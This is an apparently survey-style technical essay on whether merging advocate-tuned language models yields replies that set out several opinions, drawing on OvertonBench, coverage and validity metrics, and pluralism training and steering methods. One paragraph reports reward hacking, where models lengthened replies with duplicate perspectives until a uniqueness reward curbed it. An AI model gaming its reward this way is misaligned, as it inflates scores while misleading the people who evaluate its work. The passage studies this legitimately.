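A merged model that misjudges what share of a city's residents hold each view on car-free streets could still help a resident who wants to understand the argument. She needs a reply that explains why some people would expand them, why others want exemptions and why others would keep current access. This is Overton pluralism, which doesn't depend on those shares.

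### Many replies or one

A model can cover the window by putting every view in each reply, or by giving different views in different replies, so that a large enough sample includes them all. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures coverage over a whole sample, using book reviews. The researchers sorted the points in human reviews into topics and counted the share of topics that appeared at least once in a set of generated reviews. Gemini 2.5, writing as different personas, covered 98%. Every model covered considerably less when the researchers counted perspectives instead of topics.

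Sampling several replies from a merged model can be a good way to cover several views. In the earlier example, the city splits 45% for broad expansion (A), 10% for exemptions (B) and 45% for current access (C), while an equal merge gives those answers 19%, 62% and 19% of the time. Ten replies from the merge include all three views about 76% of the time, compared with 65% for ten replies drawn in the city's own proportions, which often miss B. The merge's wrong shares do little harm here as long as every view keeps a reasonable probability. But if tuning has narrowed the group models until their merge always answers B, more samples will not produce A or C.

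A user who asks once still gets one opinion, so the harder question is whether a merged model can survey the views in a single reply.

### Why merging two advocates might not produce a survey

Suppose a developer tunes one model on residents' essays in favour of car-free streets and another on drivers' essays against them. Each model learns a position, and each also learns to argue for one side. Any two difference vectors can be written as

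τ(residents) = s + d and τ(drivers) = s − d,

where s is their average and d is half the difference between them. The vector d mostly encodes which side to take, and s probably includes the habit of taking a side. An equal merge adds ½(s + d) + ½(s − d) = s to the base, so it cancels the positions and keeps the habit. The merged model might then argue for a compromise, such as exemptions, without mentioning either group's case. If nobody in the city wants the compromise, the reply presents no view that anyone holds.

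### Why the survey might come back

However, the base model may already be able to survey opinions. Lake and colleagues found that assistants often answer "both" to controversial yes/no questions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an assistant model gave neutral replies with several perspectives to all 84 open-ended prompts. A classifier trained on partisan language still placed the model slightly on the Republican side, but the replies showed no such lean. If tuning for advocacy only suppresses this behavior, a merge might restore it.

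The table shows how this could work, using invented percentages for the base and the two advocates and assuming that the merges give the geometric pool.

| Model | Argues for expansion | Argues for current access | Surveys the views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base assistant | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Residents' advocate | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Drivers' advocate | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Merge, coefficients of 0.5 each | 34% | 34% | 32% |
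| Merge, coefficients of 0.25 each | 21% | 21% | 58% |

Each advocate gives some probability to a survey of several views but almost none to the other's position, so merging makes a survey more likely, just as it does a middle answer. Smaller coefficients also keep more of the base model's tendency to survey views. How often the merged model does so depends heavily on the tuning, however. If each advocate surveyed only 0.5% of the time and took the other side 0.1% of the time, the equal merge would survey about 7% of the time.

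By the same arithmetic, if both advocate models are more likely to write a compromise essay than to survey the views, the merged model will be too.

In this example, the base assistant sets out several views more often than any merged model. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if the advocates contribute something the base lacks, such as the reasons drivers give when they write for themselves. A merged model that begins a survey might draw on both sets of reasons, but a user could also just ask the base model for several views.

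### Adding a model that surveys

The developer could instead tune a third model to survey opinions and include it in the merge. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar set of models. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT were trained on partisan publications and books, and DepolarizingGPT was trained on material meant to integrate left- and right-leaning perspectives. But DepolarizingGPT was meant to be politically moderate, and a moderate opinion is still only one view. A surveying model would need examples that state each side's case in terms that side's supporters accept.

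Merging can change a model's habits of response as well as its skills. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) merged a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form answers. As the weight moved from the first to the second, the share of solutions using "bottom-up" reasoning on a set of maths problems fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15%. On another benchmark, several habits changed in more complicated ways and crossed over near the halfway point. Adjusting the merge weights might therefore also change how readily a model sets out several views, although presenting opposed opinions is a different task from solving a maths problem.

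The merge rule also matters. Suppose that tuning for advocacy changes a weight by −0.04 in one model and −0.05 in another, and tuning for surveying several views changes it by +0.06 in a third. The changes sum to −0.03, so Kim and Lee's sign rule would discard the surveying model's positive change. Their extra weighting wouldn't help, because it applies only to the changes that remain. The advocacy models' changes would override the surveying model's wherever both favor arguing one side. A plain average would keep the surveying model's change, and a developer could raise that model's coefficient.

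### Counting the views in a reply

To test any of this, a developer has to score replies. Wu and Bodhwani give two measures. Let O_H be the set of views that people support and O_M the set of views in the model's reply. Then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H| and validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|,

where the vertical bars count the views in a set. Coverage is the share of supported views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people support.

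Suppose people in the city support A, B and C, and a reply presents A, B and D. D is a proposal to ban private cars everywhere, which nobody supports. The reply omits C, so it covers two of the three supported views, and because it adds D, two of the three views it presents have support.

| Views in the reply | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 67% | 67% |
| A only, from the residents' advocate | 33% | 100% |
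| B only, from a merge that compromises | 33% | 100% |
| A, B, C, D and two more invented views | 100% | 50% |

A model could get full coverage by listing everything it can think of, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity. They also recommend removing duplicates. If the reply with A, B and D stated A in two ways, counting both would raise its validity to 75%.

The merged model that argues for a compromise gets the same scores as a model that argues for one side, so coverage alone wouldn't show whether merging had made the model more moderate or led it to favor one side. The developer would also have to record which view each reply presented.

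### Asking people whether a reply represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people define which views belong in O_H. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on other people's answers and rated how well replies from eight models represented their own view, from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if its average rating from that group is at least 4.

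The benchmark, OvertonBench, averages this coverage over all the questions. For example, the votes on gun control produced six viewpoints. A reply that covered only two of them, stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters and would give the same reply 0.66.

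The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so the replies typically represented more than one view but missed most of them. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose to 0.687. A system that collects views from several models can cover more views than any one of them, but averaging the models' weights isn't the same as collecting their views.

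The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted version, below the 0.524 they would score by always covering only the largest group. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that baseline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, which would make it harder to reach an average of 4.

They also found that, across seven models and 15 questions, people tended to see models with higher coverage as less politically neutral (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the distinction between coverage and neutrality is useful. A bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views, so a merged model that compromises between views could score well on a neutrality test but not on OvertonBench.

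OvertonBench measures coverage but not validity, because participants judge only whether their own view is present. Running it on every new merge would also be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each person's ratings, and they report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores. They calculated this by replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the human scores for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh with human raters and first with Gemini. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could change the order, but an automated judge still seems too unreliable to choose between similar merges.

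*PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text, which is another problem for automated scoring. A judge that makes this mistake could credit a reply with several views when the reply only repeats one.

### What a single model can learn

A single set of weights can learn to set out several views in one response. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to list several perspectives and then summarize them, without any instruction to do so in the prompt. Their dataset pairs each social situation with at least five perspectives written by a model and reviewed by people.

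They first tuned each model on 16,000 example replies, then used reinforcement learning, sampling several replies to each prompt and rewarding each one according to how it compared with the others. Most of the reward was for coverage of the reference perspectives, measured by a similarity model that matched each perspective in the reply to at most one reference perspective. A smaller part was for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that were distinct, and the rest was for format.

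The table compares the trained models with models that were told to present several views. The middle column gives the average probability, in per cent, that a checker model assigns to the reply expressing a reference perspective. The last column gives scores on an adapted version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so they aren't comparable with the human scores above.

| Model | Fu and colleagues' test | OvertonBench, automated |
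|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Both trained models beat GPT-5.4 and Modular Pluralism on the paper's own test, which resembles the training data. Training improved Qwen3-8B by 73% on that test and by 27% on OvertonBench, where GPT-5.4 came first. The models probably learned both a general habit of listing views and the kinds of perspective in their training data.

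The uniqueness reward prevented a form of reward hacking. Without it, replies kept getting longer as training continued, and the share of perspectives that were distinct fell from 97.7% to 91.4% on situations with five reference perspectives. When Fu and colleagues gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7. The reward also has no term for validity, so a reply isn't penalized for listing a distinct perspective that nobody supports, and the results don't show how many such perspectives the models added.

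This work suggests how to make the surveying model for a merge. It also weakens the case for merging, because a single model trained directly to survey views doesn't need advocate models.

### Steering one value at a time

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, leave the weights unchanged. Their system has a pool of 31 values, including security, justice and honour. For each question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values, and a model writes one comment for each. To steer a comment towards a value, the system adds a direction to the model's internal activity h at each chosen layer:

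h′ = h + λv,

where v is the direction associated with the value and λ is the strength, which the system sets separately for each question. (This λ is not a merging coefficient.) A main model then combines the comments in the same three ways as Modular Pluralism.

Zheng and colleagues keep the comments separate because, they say, combining several directions in one reply makes the output unstable and dilutes each value. They cite earlier work that successfully combined directions for concepts that don't conflict. Merging seems similar in that it works best for compatible values. But adding a direction to a model's activity is different from averaging tuned weights, so their warning applies to merging only by analogy.

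On the health questions from VITAL, VISPA had the highest coverage with five of the seven main models. With LLaMA2-7B, it covered 35.9% of the relevant values, against 20.8% for the plain model. Ethos did better with the two Qwen2.5 models, covering 44.3% with the smaller one against VISPA's 36.5%. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) introduced Ethos, which has a model write comments as different personas and needs no steering. The table shows the results on general questions, with LLaMA2-13B as the main model.

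| Method | Overton: values covered | Steerable: accuracy | Distributional: Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 22.22% | 34.47% | 0.56 |
| Ethos | 30.03% | 37.70% | 0.38 |
| VISPA | 30.34% | 37.34% | 0.25 |

VISPA and Ethos perform almost equally on coverage and steering, so VISPA's clear advantage is in matching distributions. All three systems combine finished comments or separate answer distributions instead of averaging weights.

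### An experiment that would settle it

No paper seems to have measured the Overton coverage of a weight-merged model. Of the 29 works in Wu and Bodhwani's table, only four address Overton pluralism, and two of those, OvertonBench and PluralEval, are benchmarks.

To run the missing experiment, a developer would tune three adapters from one assistant. Two would each argue for one of two opposed groups, and the third would survey several views. The developer would then compare them on questions left out of training.

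| System | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The base assistant, with and without a request for several views | How well the model surveys before any merging |
| Each advocate alone | Whether tuning removed the habit of surveying |
| The equal merge of the advocates | Whether merging restores the habit or produces a compromise |
| The base with the surveying adapter | What the surveying adapter does alone |
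| The merge of both advocates and the surveying adapter | Whether the advocates add views that the surveying adapter misses |
| Both advocates' replies, summarized by the base | What the developer gives up by merging |

The comparison between the surveying adapter alone and the three-way merge matters most. If the merge has higher coverage and no lower validity, the advocates have contributed supported views. If its scores are the same or worse, the developer should drop the advocates. The two-way merge should also beat the base assistant prompted for several views. Otherwise, merging has no advantage over prompting.

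Members of both groups should rate the replies, and the developer should limit reply length so that a long list doesn't win by default. She should also ask each question twice, once without the user's opinion and once with it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PluralEval, which checks replies against claims from real online discussions, and reports that coverage fell when the user's belief was revealed. A merged model that presents both sides to a neutral user might still take the drivers' side when a user mentions her car.

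OvertonBench had about 60 raters per question, each answering three questions. At that rate, a test on 20 questions would need about 400 people.
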